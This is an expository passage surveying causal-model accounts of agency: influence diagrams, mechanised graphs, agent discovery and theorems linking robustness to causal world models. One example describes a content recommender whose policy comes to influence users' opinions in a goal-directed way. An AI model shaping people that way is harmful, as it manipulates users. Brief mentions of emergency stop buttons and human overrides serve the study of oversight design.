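A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph whose notation includes the outside agent. Some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are its utilities, and the rest are ordinary "chance" nodes. In an example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), a program recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The user's physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on a tracker, but the program receives only the step count. The arrow from step count to recommendation is an *information link*, which shows what information is available to the program when it decides.

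Every node except the decision has a probability distribution given its parents. The agent chooses the decision's distribution, called a policy, from outside the model. Together, the policy and the other distributions determine a joint distribution over all the variables, and so an expected utility. The agent's task is to find the policy that maximizes expected utility.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a version with structural equations and credits the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed it in 2002. A decision node has no function until an agent selects one. The diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and the usual definition of an intervention applies. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same construction to study intention. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) also leaves the root variables without a distribution,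 so someone has to supply their values as well as a rule for every decision.

Leaving the decision's equation unspecified lets us test whether the agent would benefit from seeing a variable X. We add an information link from X to the decision, keep all the other distributions fixed, and compare the best expected utility before and after. If it rises, the agent has what Everitt and colleagues call an observation incentive for X. In the two-box problem, with a reward of 1 for the prize and −1 for the frog, no policy has an expected utility above 0 without information. Adding a link from the prize's location raises the best expected utility to 1. A distribution fitted to the agent's past decisions would describe only how the agent behaves with the information it had when it made them.

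Everitt and colleagues also give, and prove correct, a test that uses only the graph. For an X that is not downstream of the decision, an incentive is possible exactly when X is d-connected to (not d-separated from) some utility that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations. Physical activity passes this test, but an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone fails it because the program already has the step count.

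The program cannot observe the fitness that results from its own recommendation, because that link would close a loop. To represent feedback, the diagram must include a later recommendation.

### Which parts of a machine belong to the environment

A robot's camera and motors are physical objects that can break, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) treats them as part of the environment. Its basic diagram has an environment state and an action for each time step, and the state includes the physical sensors and actuators. An arrow into an action node represents a signal arriving at the agent's "compute core", and an arrow out of it represents a command leaving the core.

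The model can therefore include a cracked lens or a jammed arm, but not damage to the core, because the same function π governs every action node and no state of the environment can alter it. In such a model, a blow to Emmy's head could blur her vision but not change how she makes decisions.

To find the best policy, Holtman copies the diagram, turns each decision node into an ordinary node with a trial function, and calculates the expected utility. The best policy is the trial function that gives the highest expected utility.

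Holtman also distinguishes between using a diagram as a theory of what happens and using it as a specification of what should happen. Suppose a diagram describes a game in which a player throws two dice and adds up the numbers. If she throws two ones and writes down a score of 12, the diagram is false as a theory, but it is still fine as a specification, and the player has made a mistake. Holtman uses his diagrams to specify the calculation that the core should carry out, so the fact that the core is also a physical object is no objection to them.

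A specification can even describe a world that the designer knows is not real. Holtman's designs for hypothetical machines with human-level general intelligence use one diagram for the world in which the agent learns and another for the world in which it plans. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one. Holtman uses the difference between the two worlds to build safety mechanisms, such as an emergency stop button.

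### Intention as a relation between two models

Decision nodes suit a designer who knows what an agent is for. A scientist may instead have data from a system and want to know whether an agent has been acting on it, and why. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) develops *structural final models* for this purpose, where "final" refers to goals.

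In the causal graph of their main example, the weather W and a heater H both affect the temperature T of a room, and nothing else connects W and H. But in the data the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad, and the room is always warm. The graph implies that weather and heater are independent, so it cannot account for the data.

Compagno and Zennaro consider three repairs and reject them all. The first is to adjust the heater's noise term so that the heater is on as often as the weather is bad, but this would not make it run on the days when the weather is bad. The second is to add a variable I for the agent's intention, with arrows T → I → H. This explains the pattern, but it closes a loop and makes the agent one more mechanism of the heating system, so the model no longer separates what the system does on its own from what happens when someone operates it. The third is to add time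 steps, which removes the loop but requires repeated measurements and builds one particular agent into the model.

Their own model is a twin model, like those used for counterfactuals. One copy of the system describes what would have happened if the agent had not acted. The other, whose variables have stars, describes what did happen. The agent's action is an *intentional intervention*:

do⋆(H⋆ = f(T))

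The intervention uses a rule f to set the actual heater, which is the starred one, according to T, the temperature the room would have had without the agent. Arrows run from the first copy of the variables to the starred copy and never back, so there is no cycle. The weather is the same in both copies and affects the starred heater through T, which explains why heater and weather are dependent in the data. No variable represents the agent's intention, which consists of the rule f and the choice of T as its input.

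We can apply this to the heater from the previous section, which obeyed T = W + H and H = −4T and settled at H = −4W/5. Suppose this heater is off unless the agent acts. Without the agent, T equals W, so an agent with the rule H⋆ = −4T/5 produces the same heat and temperatures as the loop did. The loop is gone because the temperature the agent responds to and the temperature it brings about are now separate variables.

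The model also suggests how to find out what an agent wants. Smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs, and the ordinary causal graph represents both effects in the same way. If someone smokes for the pleasure, removing the pleasure will change how much they smoke, but preventing the deposits will not.

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true graph and acts before the weather changes. A dependence between weather and heater is weak evidence of an agent unless the graph is known to be right, because the heater might have an outdoor sensor. They acknowledge that a researcher could add an arrow from the weather (W) to the heater (H) instead of inferring an agent, and that an agent who does exactly what the system would have done is undetectable.

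The agent in the simulation also defeats its own purpose on half the cold days. Without the agent, the heater comes on at random half the time. The agent's rule is to switch the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold, and off if not. On a cold day when the heater would have come on by itself, the room would have been warm, so the agent switches the heater off and the room ends up cold. The simulated data still show the predicted dependence. To avoid leaving the room cold, the agent's rule would also have to take into account what the heater was about to do.

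The case against intention variables is strongest for someone who wants a model without loops or time steps. Anyone else can use cyclic models or dynamic graphs. Compagno and Zennaro also want to keep one causal model fixed while different agents act on it. This does not require a second copy of the system, because a causal influence diagram also keeps its distributions when the policy changes.

### Causation from an agent's point of view

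On an *agency account*, the outside agent is part of what we mean by causation, because the notion of a cause depends on an agent's ability to bring something about. Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in 1993 that causation resembles colour, which we cannot fully explain without mentioning how creatures like us see. James Woodward, who also explains causation through interventions, objected that this makes causation too subjective. On his view, once we have chosen the variables, the causal relations among them are objective. Price replied in 2007 that even the idea of an intervention reflects our situation as agents who know about the past and act towards the future.

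Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, try to answer Woodward with a non-human agent, a machine with an energy supply, an actuator that does work on the world, a sensor on which the world does work, and a learning machine. When the actuator fires, the machine records the action and sends a copy of the record to an emulator, which predicts what the sensor will register. A comparator checks the prediction against the sensor's record and feeds the difference back to the emulator. This repeats until the predictions are good enough.

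What the machine learns is a function from actuator records to sensor records. In the notation of the history formula, it learns μ and has no model of π. The actuator record is an input that the emulator never has to explain. (Ortega and colleagues point to a similar arrangement in the brain, which sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.)

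The direction of the machine's causal model comes from physics. Sensors, actuators and learning all dissipate energy irreversibly, so the machine can only affect the future and learn about the past. What it can discover depends on its parts, so a machine with only a light source and a light detector would learn only about light. Evans and colleagues define a perspective as a class of agents with the same capabilities, and argue that all agents in the class would agree about what causes what.

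This meets the complaint that agency accounts are about humans, but Evans and colleagues accept that on their view there would be no causal relations without agents of some kind. Woodward could fairly say that this was his main worry. For modelling agents, the more useful result is that an ordinary physical system can stand outside a causal graph. The machine does so because it is outside only the model it has built.

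A different argument starts from a circularity in the definition of an intervention. An action is an intervention on X if it affects other variables only through X, but to check this we already need to know the causal graph. *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024) proposes starting from the actions instead. Given a set of elementary actions on a system, X causes Y if each action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation.

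One of their examples is a person with a savings account and a current account. She can transfer money between them and pay money into or out of the current account. Only transfers change her savings balance, and only payments change the total across the two accounts. Her savings balance is therefore a cause of her current balance. If payments went through the savings account instead, her current balance would be a cause of her savings balance.

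The direction of an arrow can also change with circumstances. When a hutch has plenty of food, adding rabbits raises the total amount eaten but not the amount per rabbit, while giving them an appetiser raises both. The amount per rabbit therefore causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits lowers the amount per rabbit without changing the total, while adding food raises both. In this case, the total causes the amount per rabbit.

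On this account, the causal arrows describe the boundary between a system and someone who acts on it, so the outside agent has a central role. It is hard to say which actions are elementary, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave the general question open. They think we can often tell for physical devices by looking at how the parts are connected, but not for bank balances or a country's national product.

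*Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (Cohen, 2022) asks when a robot's behaviour amounts to an intervention. Running a policy changes the whole physical state, including the robot's memory, and most such changes do not correspond to do(X = x) for any sensible X. For example, a robot arm intervenes on a domino if it moves that domino and disturbs nothing else, but not if it also shakes the table. Cohen observes that well-behaved interventions on separate mechanisms give the same result in either order, while a second intervention on the same variable overwrites the first. An agent has to acquire the skill of intervening, and a model that represents its actions as do-operations assumes it already has that skill.

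### The intervener has causes too

The main objection to leaving the agent outside the graph is that its actions have causes, but do(a) describes an action that nothing in the model produces.

The usual reply, like Pearl's, is that every causal model leaves something unexplained. The heater model takes the weather as given, although weather has causes too, and it can treat the agent's action the same way.

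Janzing and Garrido Mejia show how to enlarge a causal model to include variables that control the elementary actions, as a thermometer might control someone's use of a heater. Each controlling variable becomes an extra parent of the variable on which its actions intervene. If the enlarged graph has no cycles, it supports the usual inferences about independence, and the arrows inside the original system stay as they were. It was therefore not a mistake to treat the actions as coming from outside the smaller graph.

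An action can have causes and still be treated as an intervention, as long as those causes are connected to the outcome only through the action itself or through things the agent has observed. A coin toss has physical causes, but it still works as a random choice between boxes because nothing about the prize affects how the coin lands.

The two boxes can also show how this condition fails. Suppose that the frog's movements shake the table and disturb the program's random number generator, so that the program picks the prize box 80 per cent of the time. The program has no record of the shaking. It picks the left box, treats its choice as an intervention and gives the prize probability ½ of being there. The right answer is

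P(prize left | program picks left) = (½ · 0.8) / (½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.2) = 0.8

Here the program's own action is evidence, and learning from the μ terms alone discards it. If we added a sensor for the shaking, the shaking would be part of the history, the π terms would cancel again, and the agent could stay outside the graph. Otherwise we have to write the program's policy into the graph, with an arrow from the frog.

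The reply therefore has to be justified in each case. Someone who builds a thermostat or runs a randomised trial can check that nothing in the system affects the choice of action by an unrecorded route. Emmy can't check this for every part of herself, since her surroundings can affect her at any point.

The outside view can also give wrong predictions when the environment changes. The history formula lets us replace μ with a new environment and keep π, which is right for an agent whose policy is fixed. If someone gave Mr Jones grass that needed less water, a model with his old policy would predict that he keeps watering as before. To predict that he would water less, we need to add a mechanism variable for his policy to the graph, with an arrow into it from the way his grass responds to water.

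## The agent as a mechanism inside the graph that responds to other mechanisms

Mr Jones's policy violates the usual assumption that each equation in a causal model stays the same when someone changes another. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption and defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Mr Jones fits this definition, but his sprinkler doesn't, because it sprays the same amount however the grass responds to water.

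Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding out by experiment which variables are the agent's decisions and what the agent wants, so we do not have to know either in advance to apply the definition.

### Giving every variable a mechanism

Their main example is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle, and its decision D is whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its final position X matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides into the opposite square. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is D → X → U.

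The expected utilities of the two choices are

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so a mouse that knows its surroundings goes right. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two values change places, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. If both things happen, right is the better choice again. Writing p for the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go and q for the probability that the cheese is on the right, the advantage of going right is

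(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

which is positive when p and q are on the same side of one half.

The graph D → X → U cannot represent this dependence, because p is in the equation for X, q is in the equation for U, and D has no parents. A *mechanised graph* gives each of these object-level variables an extra parent, a mechanism variable, whose value is the rule for how the object-level variable depends on its other parents. Mechanism variables are written with a tilde. In the mouse's graph, X̃ is the slipperiness of the floor, Ũ is the usual place of the cheese, and D̃ is the mouse's policy. The policy depends on both the floor and the cheese, so there are arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃.

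Representing the agent as a mechanism splits the loop between agent and environment across two levels. At the object level, arrows run from the action to its consequences. At the mechanism level, they run from the mechanisms that produce those consequences back to the policy, and the graph as a whole has no cycle. Kenton and colleagues compare these backward arrows to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past. The mouse can learn about the ice and the habits of whoever puts out the cheese before it moves, so nothing travels back in time.

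Mechanised graphs may contain cycles, but only among the mechanisms. Such cycles are common when there is more than one agent. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, the best policy for each (keep left or keep right) depends on the other's policy, so each policy has an arrow to the other. The equations have two solutions: both drivers keep left, or both keep right. These solutions are different equilibria of the game. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, no pair of definite choices solves the equations. Models like these are not simple in the sense of Bongers and colleagues, so an intervention on them need not have one definite result.

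### Changing a rule and changing a value

An agent can adapt to an intervention on a mechanism, but not to one on an object-level variable. Suppose the same mouse goes through its three squares many times and can learn only from earlier runs. Picking the mouse up once and putting it down on the left is the intervention do(X = left). This changes no mechanism, so in the next run the mouse goes right as usual. Resurfacing the floor is an intervention on the mechanism X̃. The new floor is there in every run, so the mouse can discover it and change its policy.

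If someone changes the odds on the cheese for a single run without warning, the mouse still goes right and gets the cheese with probability 0.30. If the change is permanent and the mouse has had time to learn about it, the mouse goes left and gets the cheese with probability 0.70. In game theory, the first change is called a *post-policy* intervention because it comes after the players have settled on their policies, and the second is called a *pre-policy* intervention because it comes before.

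An experimenter can also use the repeated runs to measure the mechanism D̃, by watching many runs (strictly, infinitely many) after the mouse's behaviour has stopped changing. The arrows into D̃ summarise what the mouse learned in the earlier runs, and one can derive them by adding those runs to the graph.

### Ends and means

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse presumably cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate ends from means by cutting variables off from their parents in the graph. To cut off a variable, the experimenter sets its mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its parents. The experimenter has to intervene on the mechanism so that the agent can find out about the change.

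An arrow W̃ → Ṽ between two mechanisms is *terminal* if it passes two tests:

1. Ṽ can still respond to W̃ when the children of W no longer respond to W.
2. Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ when the children of V no longer respond to V.

If an arrow passes the first test, W matters apart from anything it leads to. Passing the second test shows that V responds for the sake of its own effects.

The arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy, X̃ → D̃, fails the first test, so it is not terminal. When the experimenter cuts U off from X by handing out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse is standing, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice. The arrow from the cheese to the policy, Ũ → D̃, passes because U has no children to cut off. For the second test, the experimenter cuts X off from D, perhaps with a trapdoor that drops the mouse into a random square whatever it chooses. Moving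 the cheese then makes no difference to the policy, so Ũ → D̃ passes this test too and is terminal.

The second test is needed because mechanisms can depend on one another without anyone intending it. Kenton and colleagues take an example from *Agent Incentives*, in which a program recommends content to a user. Its designers worry that it will learn to push users towards extreme opinions, because extreme users are easier to predict. They therefore reward it for the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. There is no arrow from the user's later opinions, H₂, to this reward, U, so *Agent Incentives* concludes that the program has no incentive to control those opinions.

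But the designers may have fitted the prediction formula to data on past users. If people started reacting differently to recommended content, the data would change, and so would the formula. This gives an arrow H̃₂ → Ũ. The arrow passes the first test because H₂ has no children, but it fails the second because Ũ still responds even though U has no children either. The reward is therefore correctly classified as not a decision. However, the mechanised graph now contains the path H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃, so the program's policy adapts to how its recommendations change people. Under the definition, this is evidence that the program influences them in a goal-directed way.

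The object-level graph is the same whether or not the designers fitted the formula to such data. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis based on these graphs is reliable only if the mechanisms of non-decision variables have no incoming arrows.

### Finding agents by experiment

The discovery procedure first finds all the arrows. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter fixes every other variable, changes W, and watches V. If the distribution of V changes for at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow. This *leave-one-out* test works even if the graph has cycles, because with everything else fixed, W can affect V only directly, and setting W cuts any arrow from V back to W.

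In the mouse's world, the experimenter might fix the probability that the cheese is on the right at 0.9 and make the ice worse, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25. The mouse's policy changes from right to left, so there is an arrow X̃ → D̃. If the experimenter also fixes the policy, changing the ice has no effect on the mouse's choice, so there is no arrow from X̃ to D. The mouse's mechanised graph has six variables, so there are thirty ordered pairs to test. The number of settings to try for each pair grows exponentially with the number of variables, although there are faster methods that require further assumptions.

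The paper's first algorithm runs this test on all the variables and checks that the result has the form of a mechanised graph. It stops with an error if, for example, it finds an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. Otherwise, it applies the two tests for terminal arrows to each arrow between mechanisms.

The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the object-level variables. For every terminal arrow W̃ → Ṽ, it labels V a decision and W a utility. It labels all other variables chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, either directly or through other decisions and utilities. The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, Ũ → D̃, so D is a decision, U is its utility, and X is a chance variable. If there are no terminal arrows, the algorithm finds no agents and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

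A third algorithm works in the other direction, inferring the arrows between mechanisms from a graph whose decisions and utilities are already labelled. It uses a test that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch published in 2003. To decide whether Ṽ has an arrow to D̃, we add a new parent to V and check whether that parent is d-connected to one of the agent's utilities downstream of D, given D and everything the agent observes. If so, knowing the mechanism of V could help the agent choose its policy. The algorithm does not recover arrows like the one from users' reactions to the click formula, because the labelled graph does not represent them.

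### Five assumptions and what they exclude

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct labelled graph under five assumptions:

1. The decisions and utilities of each agent form one connected group, linked by paths from decisions to utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes, every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation.
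3. If several policies are equally good, the agent picks among them in a fixed order of preference.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows.
5. By intervening on a variable's mechanism, the experimenter can make the variable any deterministic function of its parents.

The proof that the algorithms find every real decision uses all of these assumptions except the fourth. The first implies that a path leads from the decision to one of the agent's utilities. The fifth lets the experimenter make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. The second then implies that the agent chooses 1. If the experimenter inverts the last step, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 0, the agent changes its policy, and the arrow passes the first test. When the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies are equally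 good. Under the third assumption, the agent doesn't switch between them for no reason, so the arrow passes the second test too.

Under the fourth assumption, only decisions have incoming terminal arrows, which directly excludes false decisions. Excluding false utilities requires the second and third assumptions as well. Suppose W is not a utility, and the experimenter has cut W off from its children and fixed every mechanism except those of W and the decision. Changing W̃ then can't affect the agent's expected utility, so an agent that optimises and breaks ties consistently has no reason to change its policy.

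The theorem therefore protects less against false positives than it first seems to. The proof assumes that everything with an incoming terminal arrow is an agent, so it gives no reason to believe this to someone who doubts it. Without the stronger assumptions, Kenton and colleagues claim only that the procedure will find a decision if the variables include something the agent cares about and the experimenter can change that thing's mechanism enough to alter the best policy, in a way the agent can respond to.

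They also show what goes wrong without the first assumption. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can learn only by watching what the human does. The human and the robot have the same utility. The algorithms find the right arrows but assign both the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent.

In the other example, agent A's action affects only agent B's utility, and B's action affects A's utility. No path leads from A's action to A's own utility, so the algorithms mark A's decision and utility as chance variables. Yet A's policy affects A's utility, because B's policy responds to A's policy. A shopkeeper who always prosecutes shoplifters may gain nothing from any single prosecution, but the policy deters thieves. The second and third assumptions exclude agents that choose their policies for such effects, as some decision theories recommend.

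### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticise an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who treat a system as an agent if describing it as pursuing a goal is a compact way to describe its behaviour. The rock may count as an agent under that proposal, which is based only on what the system actually does. The proposal also works poorly for the mouse, whose policy is a single choice between left and right, because mentioning a goal can't shorten a description that is already so short.

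The thermostat is a harder case because it constantly responds to temperature, but by this test it is not an agent, since it would not respond to a change in how heating affects the room. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. Watt's governor is not an agent either, because it would still close the valve when the engine sped up, even if someone altered the valve so that closing it let in more steam.

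The people who designed the thermostat would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room. The thermostat together with its design process therefore does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count this larger system as an agent. In reinforcement learning, the policy is usually frozen after training. If a game's controls were then reversed, the frozen policy would keep pressing the buttons that used to work, but retraining with the reversed controls would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

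A person passes the test without this extension, because we can tell her that the controls are reversed. A program would also pass the test without it if its policy included a memory and it had learned, over many games, to try out the controls before relying on them. Whether a system needs the extension depends on how much of the adapting happens inside the finished system.

They include the creation process because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Knowing that training selected a frozen policy for reaching a certain outcome helps a lot in predicting whether the policy will steer towards that outcome. The drawback is that an agent may no longer be an object in any ordinary sense. A thermostat together with the meeting at which its designers planned it has no clear location, and the meeting was over before the thermostat existed. The same reasoning would make a spinal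 reflex part of an agent consisting of the body and its evolutionary history, because humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world. Most people would instead call a reflex the clearest case of something we do without agency.

The definition can accommodate both views, as long as we specify which system we are testing and how long it has to respond. Until we specify both, we can't say whether something is an agent.

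### Whether mechanisms can be variables

The procedure depends on an experimenter who can set each mechanism directly, and the fifth assumption requires that they can set it to any function. This is easy in a simulation and possible for ice on a floor, but far from possible for the way a person's opinions respond to what she reads. If nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and the only evidence of it is the behaviour of its object-level variable, the mechanism may seem to exist only in the mind of whoever drew the graph.

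A related worry is the direction of the arrows. If X̃ stands for what the mouse believes about the ice, the arrow should run from X to X̃, because the mouse learns how slippery the floor is by slipping.

The second worry has a good answer. In the mechanised graph, X̃ stands for the ice itself, which causes the slips. What the mouse learns from the slips is one of the steps by which X̃ affects D̃. The graph leaves out these steps, just as an arrow from smoking to cancer leaves out the chemistry. Someone who wants to study the mouse's beliefs would need to add them as further variables.

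The first worry is more serious, and Kenton and colleagues partly concede it. They tell modellers that it must be clear how to measure and intervene on every variable, including mechanisms, because otherwise the variable's causal relations are ill-defined. They say their procedure could be carried out in principle, and they also recommend it as a thought experiment for deciding which graph is correct. A thought experiment can still expose a mistake, as it did with the recommendation program, where imagining a change in how users react was enough to show the missing arrow. But it relies on what we already believe about the system, so we can't use it to discover an agent in a system we don't understand.

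It can also be hard to say which variables are mechanisms, and researchers have disagreed about it. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, studying agents whose actions a human can override, drew the agent's policy as an ordinary node, with an arrow from the override to the policy. Kenton and colleagues point out that this makes it look as though the agent observes each override before it acts. In their version, the policy is a mechanism that responds to the rule for overriding, while each action depends only on the state of the world.

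The repeated runs distinguish mechanisms, which stay the same from run to run, from object-level variables, which can differ. This suits a mouse that learns slowly, but a person can change her policy permanently after reading a single letter, and other people may expect her to. That looks like an arrow from an object-level variable, the letter, to a mechanism, and the first algorithm would stop with an error. One solution is to treat her policy as a longer rule that always included what to do after such a letter. The letter then becomes one of her observations, and the rule stays fixed. Game theorists usually handle the problem this way, although it attributes to her a plan for letters that she has never thought about.

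### Choosing the variables

Labels such as "decision" and "utility" also depend on which variables the graph contains. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the mouse's position X has no children, and its policy still responds to the ice. The arrow X̃ → D̃ is then terminal, so the algorithms mark X as the mouse's utility, as if the mouse wanted to be on the right for its own sake. If we put the cheese back and leave out the mouse's choice instead, its position becomes the decision. Kenton and colleagues accept this and describe a choice of variables as a frame for modelling the system.

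The number of agents can also depend on the frame. In *actor-critic* learning, one part of a program, the critic, estimates each action's reward, and another part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest estimate. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. In a graph with all these variables, the algorithms find two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility increases as its estimate gets closer to the actual reward. In a smaller graph, action → state → reward, the algorithms find one agent, whose utility is the reward.

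Both descriptions are correct, but a mixture of the two is not. If we include the critic's variables but treat the actor as an ordinary mechanism, the graph has a single agent, the critic, which seems to optimise only for accuracy. Anyone who analysed the critic's incentives would wrongly conclude that the program is not trying to influence the world or its reward, although the actor and critic together are. The larger graph also shows that the actor's policy responds to the way actions change the world only indirectly, through the critic's policy.

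The possible values of a variable should also cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. The advice on variables still leaves the modeller a lot of freedom, so two careful people could follow it and disagree about where the agents are.

### What an agent must know in order to adapt

By this definition, a mouse that responds to a single change in its surroundings is already an agent. But Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that can respond well to every change must have learned a causal model of its environment.

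The model is a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. The environment can change through *local interventions*, which apply a fixed function to a variable's value without regard to the other variables. Examples include setting the variable to a constant, adding 2 to it, and swapping yes and no. Random mixtures are also allowed, such as one intervention with 30 per cent probability and another with 70 per cent. The agent knows which intervention has occurred and must choose a policy without further training. Its *regret* is the difference between its expected utility and the best possible.

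If the agent has zero regret after all such changes, then for almost all diagrams its policies determine the causal graph over everything upstream of the utility, along with all the probabilities. If its regret is small, its policies determine an approximate model whose errors are roughly proportional to the regret, though some weak arrows may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can use it to find a low-regret policy.

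The proof treats the agent as an expert whom one can question only by watching what it does. Consider an invented example. The agent bets on whether a road is wet and wins 1 if it is right. We want to know how likely the road is to be wet if we make it rain. We tell the agent that we have made it rain, and it bets on "wet", so the probability must be at least one half. To find the exact number, we mix in a second intervention. With probability r we dry the road ourselves, and otherwise we make it rain. The agent knows r but not which of the two happened. As we raise r from zero, there comes a point at which the agent switches its bet to "dry", and at that point the two bets must be equally good:

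(1 − r) · P(wet | do(rain)) = ½

If the agent switches at r = 3/8, the probability is 0.8. A similar series of bets might show that the road is wet with probability 0.1 when we prevent the rain. Since the two numbers differ, rain affects the road. If rain and wet roads merely had a common cause, the numbers would be the same. Richens and Everitt show that we can recover the whole model by offering enough bets of this kind, including relations between variables that the agent never observes.

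The example also shows why the error in our estimate stays in proportion to the agent's regret. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch bets too early or too late, but only where the two bets differ in value by at most 0.05, so our estimate could be anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84.

The theorem includes the qualifier "almost all" because the method fails in some finely balanced environments. For example, if the agent's utility depends only on the average of Y, and X affects how widely Y varies but not its average, the agent's choices will not reveal that X affects Y. The theorem also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment, because an agent with one bet that is best in any weather could choose it without knowing anything about roads.

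Here, "learned a causal model" means that the agent's policies across all the changes, taken together, contain the same information as the model. A table listing the best policy for each possible change would satisfy the theorem, although nobody would say that the table reasons about causes. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how the agent works internally.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often cite as showing that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem strictly proves only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, which can be true in trivial ways. Their own result improves on this by showing that robustness to changes requires a model. Watt's governor regulates well but isn't robust in this sense, so their result gives no reason to think that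 it contains a model of the engine. But if a doctor moves to a new ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment, and still makes good decisions from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

The theorem is limited by two conditions. The agent has to be robust to local interventions on every variable in the environment, which no real agent is. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would reveal part of the model. The original proof also requires that the decision not affect anything in the environment that affects the utility. Betting on the weather and classifying images satisfy this condition. The mouse does not, because its decision affects its position. Neither does anything else in a loop with its environment.

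They thought this second condition served mainly to simplify the proofs. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, a doctoral thesis summary presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Ceriscioli (2026) reports work with Mohan that extends the result to decisions that affect the environment and to sequences of decisions. One example is a sprinkler controller that waters a lawn according to the month, gaining utility when the lawn is moist and losing it when water is wasted. What an experimenter can recover still depends on the kind of task, how close to optimal the agent is, and what the experimenter knows beforehand.

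Agents that adapt less may need to know less about their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal *myopic* agent, which cares only about the immediate result of each action, does not need to learn how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another.

A robust agent must have a causal model, but that fact alone does not show how the agent could get one. Suppose that a program learns to predict a disease from a symptom, using only records of patients. The records fit a graph in which the disease causes the symptom just as well as one in which the symptom causes the disease. The two graphs give different best predictions after someone suppresses the symptom, so training on those records alone cannot guarantee that the program will adapt to that change. The program would also need data from patients whose symptoms someone had changed, or an assumption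 about which way the arrow runs.

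## The agent as the product of learning or selection written into the graph

The arrow from the usual place of the cheese to the mouse's policy summarises what the mouse learned on earlier runs. A dynamic graph can include those runs, and then every arrow points forward in time. Such a graph shows the agent as a product of learning or natural selection.

### Learning which lever pays

Consider an invented gambling machine with two levers. The left lever pays one coin with probability 0.8, and the right lever pays one with probability 0.3. A program pulls the left lever with probability p, starting at p = 0.5, and learns by a rule that the economist John Cross proposed in 1973. A pull that pays nothing changes nothing. A pull that pays a coin moves the probability of that lever a fraction α of the way towards 1:

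p becomes p + α(1 − p) after a coin from the left lever

p becomes p − αp after a coin from the right lever

Let α be 0.4. In the first round, the program wins from the left lever with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which raises p to 0.7. It wins from the right lever with probability 0.15, which lowers p to 0.3. Otherwise p stays at 0.5. The average of these results is 0.55. For any p, the expected change is

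p · 0.8 · α(1 − p) − (1 − p) · 0.3 · αp = αp(1 − p)(0.5)

If p changed by exactly this amount in every round, it would rise from 0.5 to 0.55, then 0.60, and on towards 1. Actual runs scatter around this path and stay close to it only if α is small.

For each round, the dynamic graph has a lever Xₜ, a payoff Uₜ and a policy X̃ₜ, whose value is p. It also has a payoff rule Ũ, which consists of the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. The lever depends on the policy, and the payoff depends on the lever and the payoff rule. The next policy, X̃ₜ₊₁, depends on the current policy, lever and payoff. The payoff rule therefore affects the next policy along the path Ũ → Uₜ → X̃ₜ₊₁, which runs forward in time.

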